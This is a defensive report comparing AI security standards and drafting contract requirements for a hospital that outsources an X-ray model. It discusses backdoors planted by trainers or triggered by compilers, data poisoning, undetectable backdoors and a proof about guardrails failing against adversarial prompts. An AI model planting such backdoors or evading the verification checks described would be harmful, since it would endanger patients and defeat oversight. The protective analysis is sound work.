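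Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only text here with the force of law. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, these systems must include measures against attacks that manipulate their training data or the pre-trained components used in training. A backdoored base model would count as a manipulated pre-trained component.

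Medical software that needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale generally counts as high-risk, so the X-ray model probably would if the hospital were in the EU. The Act places this duty on the "provider", which it defines as the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that commissions a model for its own radiologists may therefore be the provider in law, even though a contractor trained it. ETSI also notes that a system operator can become a provider under the Act by making changes to a system. The hospital should ask a lawyer before it assumes that the contractor is responsible for complying with Article 15.

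The article doesn't mention compilers, random numbers or attestation, and its term "appropriate" is too vague to test. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A client should confirm the date in the current consolidated text of the Act, since many compliance guides still give the original dates.

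The detail is supposed to come from prEN 18282, a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing to support the Act. Once the Commission has formally cited the finished standard, a system that meets it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of Article 15. EN 304 223 covers similar topics but does not carry this presumption. A contract that will run for several years could require the contractor to move to the finished standard once the Commission has cited it.

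ISO/IEC 27090 is an international guidance document on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in 2025, so a client should check its status before citing it. Because it sets no requirements, a contractor can use it to plan its defences but can't be certified as complying with it.

### The documents compared

The table compares five documents from the point of view of the hospital with the X-ray model. It includes NIST's unfinished outline because that is the only one written specifically for predictive models.

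| Document and status | Outsourced design, training and inference | Threat model | Trust in software | Trust in hardware | Test for an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223: European standard since December 2025, voluntary | Covers outside components, providers and cloud contracts in general terms | Required, but need not list outside parties | Requires secure supply-chain processes; nothing on compilers or random numbers | Nothing on attestation | Yes for hashes; few other provisions are precise enough |
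| TS 104 033: ETSI specification since May 2026, voluntary | Covers hosting for training and inference, but not design | Uses ETSI's own threat analysis | Recommends checking the model before use; nothing on compilers or random numbers | Requires secure boot; mentions attestation in an example | Yes for some requirements, such as disabled debugging ports |
| NIST outline for IR 8605A: discussion draft of January 2026 | Covers models hosted by a third party, but not design | Proposed as a control for developers | Proposes controls on provenance and integrity; nothing specific on compilers or random numbers | Proposes controls on authenticity and firmware; nothing specific on attestation | Not yet, though assessment procedures exist for the underlying controls |
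| Joint guidance from Australia and partners: revised March 2026, advice only | Covers everything up to a fully outsourced system | Recommended | Recommends bills of materials and integrity checks; nothing on compilers or random numbers | Recommends signed firmware and verified boot; nothing on attestation | No |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act: law, with disputed application dates | Mentions pre-trained components | Not in this article | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | No; prEN 18282 is meant to supply the detail |

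## Why the standards leave the trust assumptions open

None of the five documents compared deals specifically with compilers or random number generators, and none requires a host to offer attestation. Several explanations are plausible, and which is right matters to the hospital because its contract can fill a gap if nobody has written the rule yet, but not if no rule would work.

### Properties without a pass mark

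An assessor needs a test that separates a pass from a fail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test, so no complete test can exist for the statement "The trainer planted no backdoor". If a standard required this statement, contractors would sign it, but assessors could not check it. NIST reported that participants at its January 2026 workshop on the Cyber AI Profile described testing AI systems as a common difficulty.

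But this explains only part of the gap. The hospital can check whether a compiled model gives the same answers as the original, or whether a server's signed report matches the approved software. Both checks have a clear pass mark, yet the standards leave them out too. A rule can also govern a process when nobody can test every product. A cannery can't open every tin to look for botulism, so food regulators make it record how long and at what temperature it heated each batch. A sealed training record, checked by random reruns, would serve a similar purpose.

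### Roles and the components between them

Many of the more than 1,400 comments on the Cyber AI Profile concerned who is responsible for what. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a working session on 12 May proposed four roles: developers, deployers, end users, and the managers and board members who govern the organisation. NIST prefers to attach roles to each outcome in the profile, so that a company could show an auditor that "someone is responsible for every cybersecurity activity".

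The makers of chips and compilers have no role in this scheme. Hardware and supporting software appear only as supply-chain assets that a client lists and manages. This is a problem when a weakness depends on two components. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the model behaves normally until an honest compiler introduces a tiny rounding difference. A deployer who tests the delivered file and compiles it with official software has done everything a role-based checklist is likely to require, as has the compiler's maintainer, but nobody has a duty to test the model and compiler together.

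NIST asked participants how to spread accountability across the supply chain and whether other parties share it. The answer is still open. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, after a workshop with more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

Earlier guidance paid little attention to the question. For a session in August 2025, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Sessions* (2025) scored how strongly publications by organisations such as Google, MITRE and the EU's cybersecurity agency emphasised each category of NIST's framework. On a scale from 0 to 1, supply-chain risk management scored 1.0, while roles and responsibilities scored 0.06. NIST produced the scores only to start a discussion, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between them is large.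 That gap is consistent with the British survey, in which most firms relied on their vendors' assurances.

This explanation accounts best for the missing rules on compilers. The hospital can fix the problem it describes with a contract that names a person who must test the compiled model, whatever that person's role is called.

### Separate committees and vendors' threat models

Different groups write the rules for chips, software and machine learning. NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop* reports that participants at the April 2025 event called for education and joint work to bridge the knowledge gap between AI and cybersecurity experts. ETSI's documents suggest a similar divide. ETSI discussed trusted execution environments in a 2022 hardware report, but its 2025 baseline standard for AI doesn't mention attestation.

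SP 800-53 covers hardware, firmware, software and suppliers in one catalogue, yet NIST's outline of AI controls drawn from it has nothing specific on attestation, so separate committees can't be the whole explanation. The division does explain why so few documents record how one layer depends on another. NIST notes that an AI system's security is closely tied to that of its infrastructure, and suggests using its frameworks for the two together. The client then has to notice for itself that, for example, a GPU's protection depends on a CPU whose maker excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

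Those exclusions may also discourage standards bodies from setting stricter requirements. If ETSI had required protection against cheap devices in the memory slots, few existing servers could have complied. This would explain why ETSI only recommends most of the measures that protect clients from their hosts, although the cost of replacing older machines would explain it equally well.

### The fear of going out of date

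Participants in the January workshop asked NIST not to make the profile too specific, because technology changes quickly. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time among the main themes. By April, NIST preferred to remove the profile's priority rankings, partly because they could make the document outdated, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on 28 April.

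The vocabulary is changing too. In November, NIST (2026) published a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks, now focused on AI agents, and invited comments until 18 December. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform other standards, so people writing those standards are using terms that may still change.

However, many of the subjects missing from the standards are old. Gu and colleagues described backdoors planted by an outside trainer in 2017, and the Dual_EC_DRBG affair became public in 2013. A rule can also be precise without naming a method that will soon be obsolete. For example, "The supplier lists every compiler, library and random number generator it used, with version and hash" would have made sense ten years ago and probably still will in ten years.

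NIST is considering a step in this direction. In its May essay, it suggests minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, including signatures, a hash of the runtime and attestation data that would let an auditor identify the deployed model. The suggested fields don't include the compiler or the random number generator. Some commenters wanted to drop the bill of materials from the profile because its standards and tools are immature. NIST prefers to keep it but concedes that defining the fields could distract from the profile's purpose.

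### The case for existing standards

Many practitioners doubt that AI needs its own security standard. NIST reports that stakeholders throughout the consultation have strongly opposed creating something new for AI cybersecurity and want the profile to build on what exists. It gives the example of encryption, which works the same way for model weights as for any other stored data. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that its Cybersecurity Coalition asked for closer alignment with existing frameworks to make the profile easier to adopt. When standards overlap, a small contractor that must answer the same questions for each one has less time to secure its systems.

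The preliminary draft used the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever NIST had found no special considerations for AI. Some commenters objected that this can obscure the distinct needs of AI systems. NIST now prefers "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which is clearer about what NIST knows. But the proposed definition adds that an organisation's existing activities are sufficient in such cases, which doesn't follow, because there may be a problem that nobody has looked for.

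The malicious releases of LiteLLM and a backdoor planted by the hospital's contractor, both attacks from earlier sections, help test the claim that ordinary standards are enough.

| Ordinary control | Malicious LiteLLM release | Contractor's backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the file with an approved original | The release doesn't match the pinned version | No clean original exists |
| Limit access | Keeps the malware away from some passwords | The contractor needs access to the weights to do its job |
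| Monitor outgoing connections | Can reveal the theft | The backdoor need not send anything |
| Check lists of known threats | Works once somebody has reported the release | Nobody else has seen this model |
| Restore the previous version | Removes the malware | Removes the training as well |

Ordinary security controls address almost every step of the LiteLLM attack, and the package's use with language models hardly matters. These controls mostly compare a file with a known good original. But the contractor's backdoored file is the original and has a valid signature, so the comparison doesn't reveal the backdoor.

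Ordinary standards offer some safeguards against the contractor, such as background checks and a right to audit. But they don't require the auditor to request the checkpoints, data order and random seed, which are all needed to rerun the training. Supporters of existing standards are right about the attacks that have reached real users so far, and probably right that a separate standard would mostly repeat what exists. A few added controls for training and conversion would fill much of the gap. Participants in the April 2025 workshop seem to have wanted something similar, since they asked for less redundancy between frameworks and for measures tailored to AI, including model signing and certification.

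### NIST's mathematical argument for continuous monitoring

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of its 2025 taxonomy. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails (rules that block forbidden requests) can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST presents this as a reason to give up "one and done" security. If a similar limit applied to security requirements in general, the hospital could hardly rely on a written contract.

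In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) considers attackers who can only send prompts to a chatbot or agent, where a policy blocks some of the prompts. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because anyone can add a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt to make a longer blocked prompt. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. Vassilev proves that, for every checker, some true statement about a blocked prompt has no proof that the checker will accept.

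The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt and n is a whole number.

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Suppose the checker can confirm the statement for some x, however large n is. Then somebody can write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x that the checker confirms.
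3. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes up about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and n is one million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
4. A program of 10,020 bits has now produced a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker can't confirm the statement for any x.

The unprovable fact concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and every x in the proof is, by definition, a prompt that the policy blocks. The theorem even holds for a guardrail that rejects all prompts, which no attacker could evade. The proof therefore does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, though that may well be true of every useful chatbot. A version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, relies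 on the same kind of statement and has the same weakness.

Experience supports the conclusion better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible even without the theorem, because a new rule can stop a prompt that worked the day before.

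At most, this argument counts against relying on fixed requirements alone, not against setting them for suppliers. A requirement such as "the server loads only the file with this hash" can be checked definitively for every file without interpreting language. A more practical reason not to rely on fixed requirements alone, given by the Cybersecurity Coalition, is that AI systems change after approval through updates, retraining and new uses. A contract can also make monitoring a fixed requirement, for example by specifying a weekly retest.

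Monitoring can't replace the checks before deployment either. If one scan in a million contains the trigger for a backdoor, a hospital that takes 300 X-rays a day will encounter it by chance about once in nine years, but an attacker could use the trigger on any day.

### How cryptographic modules became testable

Buyers of encryption products once had a similar problem, because well-encrypted and badly encrypted data can look equally random. The US government published a standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-1, in 1994. The following year, NIST and Canada's Communications Security Establishment set up a programme to validate products against it. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and the two agencies review its report before issuing a certificate. The current version is FIPS 140-3.

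The programme works partly because the vendor must define the module's boundary and specify what is inside, and because many of the functions inside have exact right answers. For a given key and message, a standard encryption algorithm such as AES produces one correct result, so the laboratory can send test inputs and compare the outputs with known values.

The standard also defines the threat model rather than leaving it to the vendor. The standard has four levels, and the higher ones cover physical attacks. At level 2, tampering with a module must leave signs, and at level 3 the module must respond, for instance by erasing its keys when somebody opens the cover. NIST lists the approved algorithms in separate documents, which it can update without rewriting the standard. Vendors pay for the tests because US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information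 with cryptography.

Validation has missed some flaws. Dual_EC_DRBG was an approved generator, so a module that used it could get a certificate. In 2017 researchers found that a software library used in certified devices, made by the chip maker Infineon, generated encryption keys that attackers could break. A certificate also covers only particular versions of a module, and validation has often taken more than a year, so a buyer may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version without a certificate.

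Much of the machine learning toolchain could go through a similar programme. A random number generator has a clear boundary and a specified output, and a training step has one right answer if the trainer and the laboratory control the rounding. But no buyer as large as the US government refuses to purchase these components without a certificate. The trained weights are harder to certify, because a laboratory can confirm that a file has the right hash but has no list of correct answers for the scans that the hospital will take next year.

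## Writing the security requirements and the contract

No laboratory can certify the hospital's X-ray model, so the hospital has to write its own requirements. It can start with the column of its threat model that lists what it takes on trust. For each entry, the hospital can demand evidence, change the arrangement so that it no longer depends on the other party's word, or accept the risk in writing.

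### From a trust assumption to a requirement

One entry in the column is "The contractor deletes the scans". Under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a public buyer can order its supplier to destroy the buyer's data and demand "feasible evidence" that it has done so. But no document can prove that the contractor kept no second copy, so the hospital would do better not to send the scans.

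Evidence is more useful for other entries, provided they are worded precisely. "The contractor shall protect the integrity of the model" gives an assessor nothing to check. A better version is "Before each delivery, the contractor signs a list of the hashes of all delivered files, and the hospital refuses any file that is not on the list." An assessor can check this in minutes by recalculating the hashes.

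Each requirement should state who must do what and what evidence the client receives. It should also name the attack it protects against and one it does not. The signed list protects against someone swapping a file on its way to the hospital, but not against a backdoor that the contractor planted before signing. If no other requirement covers that backdoor, it belongs on the list of accepted risks.

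### Three levels of assurance

At the first level, the client relies on contract terms and signed artefacts, such as hashes, test reports and a bill of materials. These show which files arrived and who is responsible for them. This level is enough for a model that sorts photographs for the hospital's website, because staff would notice a mistake and it would harm nobody.

The second level adds attested hardware and random rechecking. It would suit software that suggests billing codes from patients' records. The records are sensitive, but a clerk can correct a wrong code, and the main worry about accuracy is a provider that cheats often.

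At the third level, the client has an independent party repeat the work, or does the work itself. Repeating a step at least doubles its cost, and doing everything in-house would defeat the purpose of outsourcing. A client should therefore choose a level for each step.

Random checks can miss rare cheating, so whether they are enough depends largely on how much harm a wrong output could do. If one wrong answer could kill a patient, or one dishonest training step could plant a backdoor, that part of the pipeline needs the third level, provided the client can afford it.

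Rechecking can't detect whether sensitive data has been copied, so the client has to isolate that data, either on attested hardware or on its own machines.

The client also has to consider how easily it could replace the provider. Threatening to leave gives the client little leverage if leaving would take six months, as DoorDash estimated for one family of Chinese models. A client in that position should keep its own copies of the weights, code and records wherever the provider allows it.

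### The hospital's specification

The hospital's first threat model had the contractor train the model on the contractor's machines. But training takes only a few hours on one GPU, and if the hospital has the resources to repeat the whole run, it can do the original run itself. The contractor can develop the training program on public collections of chest X-rays, and the hospital can then run the program on its own scans.

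The hospital also converts the model in-house. It still rents servers for the live system, because emergency scans arrive at night and it can't guarantee that its own computer will always be running. The base model gets the first level of assurance, and training and conversion get the third. The rented servers get the second, which the hospital strengthens by rechecking every answer.

| Step | Who does what | Evidence | Answers | Does not answer |
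|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The hospital builds a standard architecture from a common library and loads only safetensors weights with an approved hash and signer | Record of each check | Backdoored architectures; files that run code; replaced downloads | A backdoor in the publisher's weights |
| Design | The contractor lists the version and hash of every package its program uses, and an engineer from an unconnected firm reads the program | Package list; signed review | Undeclared packages; obvious backdoors in the code | Malicious code that the engineer overlooks |
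| Training | The hospital names the random number generator, picks the seed after receiving the final program, and trains on its own machine with no network connection | Training log; hash of the weights | Copying of scans by the contractor; swapped weights; doctored random numbers | A backdoor planted by the program itself |
| Training | A second radiologist labels 500 randomly chosen training scans again | List of disagreements | Widespread wrong labels | A handful of poisoned scans |
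| Training | The hospital gives the contractor neither the weights nor an account on the live system | Monthly list of accounts | Scans hidden in the weights | Theft of the weights by somebody else |
| Conversion | The hospital quantises and compiles the model, then tests the converted file on the live type of GPU. The model must flag at least 190 of 200 held-back scans with a collapsed lung and clear at least 4,560 of 4,800 without | Test report with the file's hash | Wrong files; training mistakes; serious damage from conversion | Backdoors with rare triggers |
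| Hardware | The host supplies unshared servers in a named data centre, and the hospital releases the key to the weights only after a valid attestation report from a listed processor | Signed report at every start | Administrators who read scans or swap the model | Devices in the memory slots; flaws in the chips |
| Inference | The hospital recomputes every flag from the unconverted model within 24 hours | Daily list of disagreements | Altered flags; swapped models; backdoors activated by conversion | A backdoor in the original weights |
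| Inference | Radiologists record every collapsed lung the model missed, and the hospital suspends the model after more than ten in a week | Weekly count | Frequent errors from any cause | A trigger used once |

The radiologists relabel only a sample because their time is expensive. At one minute per scan, 500 scans take about eight hours, while all 50,000 would take more than 800. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the spot-check formula gives a 1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. But five poisoned scans were enough for the attack by Feng and colleagues, and with five wrong labels among 50,000, the chance of sampling at least one is only 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%. Radiologists also sometimes disagree in good faith, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of poisoning.

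The hospital can recheck all the daily flags in minutes, so it doesn't need to sample them. If it rechecked only 30 of its 300 daily scans, a host that altered one flag a month would escape detection about 90% of the time.

The limit of ten missed collapsed lungs also comes from a calculation. If 4% of daily scans show a collapsed lung, as in the test set, the hospital sees about 84 a week, and a model that finds 95% of them misses about four. Chance alone would produce more than ten misses in a week about once in five years.

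The acceptance threshold needs similar care. A model that finds exactly 95% of collapsed lungs in the long run would fail the 200-scan test about four times in ten. The contractor should know this before agreeing to the threshold.

These are the risks that remain:

| Accepted risk | Reason | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|
| The base model or the contractor's program contains a backdoor with a rare trigger | No test can rule it out | Medical director |
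| A few poisoned scans escape the second reading | Relabelling every scan would cost too much | Head of radiology |
| The host tampers with the memory, or somebody exploits a flaw in the chips | The chip makers exclude most physical attacks, and the hospital can't inspect the servers | Chief executive |
| An altered flag delays a patient before the daily comparison reveals it | Radiologists still read every scan | Medical director |
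| The host suffers an outage | Radiologists read the scans in order of arrival | Medical director |

Each acceptance should expire after a year, or sooner if the hospital changes a provider.

### Published clauses the hospital can borrow

The EU model clauses are a working document for public buyers and don't represent the Commission's official position, but IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes them as fast becoming a reliable source of best practice for private contracts. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk.

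In the US, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, put a clause on large language models into effect on 19 October 2026. It would not cover the X-ray model, but it would be relevant to a federal hospital buying the transcript summariser. The third source, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, lists terms that banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU must include in their contracts with technology providers.

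The hospital shouldn't copy the EU model clauses unchanged. The buyer fills in most of their annex on security measures, so the specification above can go there. The annex's standard wording requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which leaves out a dishonest supplier. Another clause lets the supplier judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable, but the hospital has given that decision to its own named staff. The article on data is written for a supplier with full access to the data, so the hospital has to rewrite it. Commenting on an earlier version, Sanchez-Graells warned in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that such clauses would carry the AI Act's shortcomings into public contracts.

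#### Subcontractors

DORA requires a single written document that describes every service and states whether the provider may subcontract material parts of a critical service, as Advisera's *Article 30* sets out. The EU model clauses also require the supplier to describe any pre-trained systems and tools it got from third parties. The hospital needs both disclosures because a backdoor can come from a subcontractor or from a downloaded component.

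*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA clause is narrower, with duties that extend only to subcontractors that handle government data. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had argued during the consultation that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That principle works for confidentiality but not for integrity, because the publisher of a base model can plant a backdoor without seeing the client's data.

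However, a contract may not be able to bind that publisher. The June draft would have passed duties down to developers of open-weight models, and PSC (2026), a trade association for US government contractors, called those duties unworkable. The hospital, too, has no negotiated contract with a publisher whose weights it downloads, so its specification relies on technical checks for the base model.

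#### Versions and notice of changes

The EU model clauses require updated documents after a "Substantial Modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. A supplier could honestly believe that switching from 16-bit to 4-bit weights affects neither. The hospital should define a change to its own files as any difference in the hash of the weights, runtime or settings. It reaches the summariser through an API, so the contract should pin a dated version of the summariser and list the changes that require notice, including those to the number format, hidden instructions and filters.

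Under the GSA clause, a contractor that replaces a model must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models together for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 days if it is minor. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers borrow this structure and use the time to run their own tests on both models.

The contractor has seven days to notify the client after identifying a change that makes a model materially worse. At 200 transcripts a day, the summariser could write 1,400 summaries in that time. The hospital group should ask for notice before any planned change and a much shorter deadline for problems that the provider discovers later.

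Resellers add further delay. If another company controls the model's retirement, the GSA clause gives the contractor five business days to pass on that company's notice. In Zava's example, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice in September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a reseller took a week to pass on that notice and the client spent 30 days testing, the client would have 24 days left to switch.

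The GSA clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The hospital should also copy this term, because a supplier's standard conditions might otherwise still allow the supplier to change the model whenever it likes.

#### Audits and incident reports

The EU model clauses allow one audit per calendar year and another after any substantial modification. The buyer can send an independent auditor, interview staff and visit the supplier's premises. It normally pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes nothing if the audit reveals a breach. DORA requires unrestricted audit rights, according to ITLawCo's *Article 30 of DORA*.

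The GSA clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as deployed. Otherwise, a provider that had substituted a different model could direct the auditor to a separate copy that runs the right one.

An audit right is of little use if the contract exempts the records the auditor needs. The June draft of the GSA clause did not require contractors to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A client that copied this exemption might be unable to rerun any training. If a contractor trains on its own machines, the contract should name the checkpoints, data order, seeds and package versions as records the contractor must disclose, and the client can promise to keep them confidential.

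According to the Wiley alert, contractors have 72 hours to notify the government of a material violation of the GSA clause. The EU model clauses require a procedure for reporting serious incidents but set no deadline. The parties could disagree about what counts as "material", so the hospital should list events that always count, such as a stolen signing key, a malicious package or an unexplained hash. It could require a telephone call within 24 hours of the first suspicion and a written report within 72. If the deadline ran from confirmation instead, a provider could delay its report by investigating slowly.

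#### Records and exit

Under the EU model clauses, the supplier keeps the system's automatic logs until the contract ends and then hands them over. Those logs cover only the running system, so a client that outsources training needs a separate clause for the training records. The client should keep the training records for as long as it uses the model, because a backdoor may go undetected for years.

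This can conflict with the duty to delete data. At the end of a contract, the GSA clause requires the contractor to delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, caches and backups, and to document the deletion in writing. Checkpoints can contain memorised patient data, so the contractor shouldn't keep them either. The contract should therefore require the contractor to hand over the records first, let the client confirm that it can read them, and only then delete its own copies.

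DORA requires provisions for moving to another provider or bringing the service in-house. A client that leaves usually can't take a closed model's fine-tuned weights, but it can keep its training examples and acceptance tests in ordinary files and use them to adapt another model. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled its Evals tool to shut down on the same day the Claude version was due to retire, so a client shouldn't store its only copy of the tests with a provider.

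The client may also have to pay much of the cost of leaving a contractor. After a termination for cause, the final GSA clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the value of the affected order. The clause also lets the government suspend use of the model at any time. The hospital needs the same right in its contracts. Otherwise, it could be in breach if it suspends a model under its own rule on missed collapsed lungs.

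### Signs of a weak specification

A reviewer can often spot a weak specification without any knowledge of machine learning:

- The supplier's certificate covers its office systems but not the model. A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, a common information security standard, comes with a statement of scope. If the scope includes email and laptops but not the machines that train the model, the certificate is no evidence about the training.
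- The threat model names no party as untrusted. It probably considers only outside hackers and accepts the provider's own reports as evidence.
- "Attestation" turns out to mean a signed letter. Contractors can support their compliance with the GSA clause through subcontractors' attestations, which are statements by people. The hospital's hardware requirement needs a report signed by a chip.
- Important duties depend on "reasonable efforts" or "appropriate measures". An assessor will find it hard to fail a supplier that says it tried.
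- The test report gives the model's name but no hash, so nobody can tell whether the supplier tested the file that is now running.
- The contract grants a right to audit, but nobody has set a date or a budget for the first audit.
- The list of accepted risks is empty. Every arrangement in this field leaves some risk, so either nobody looked for it or nobody was willing to sign.
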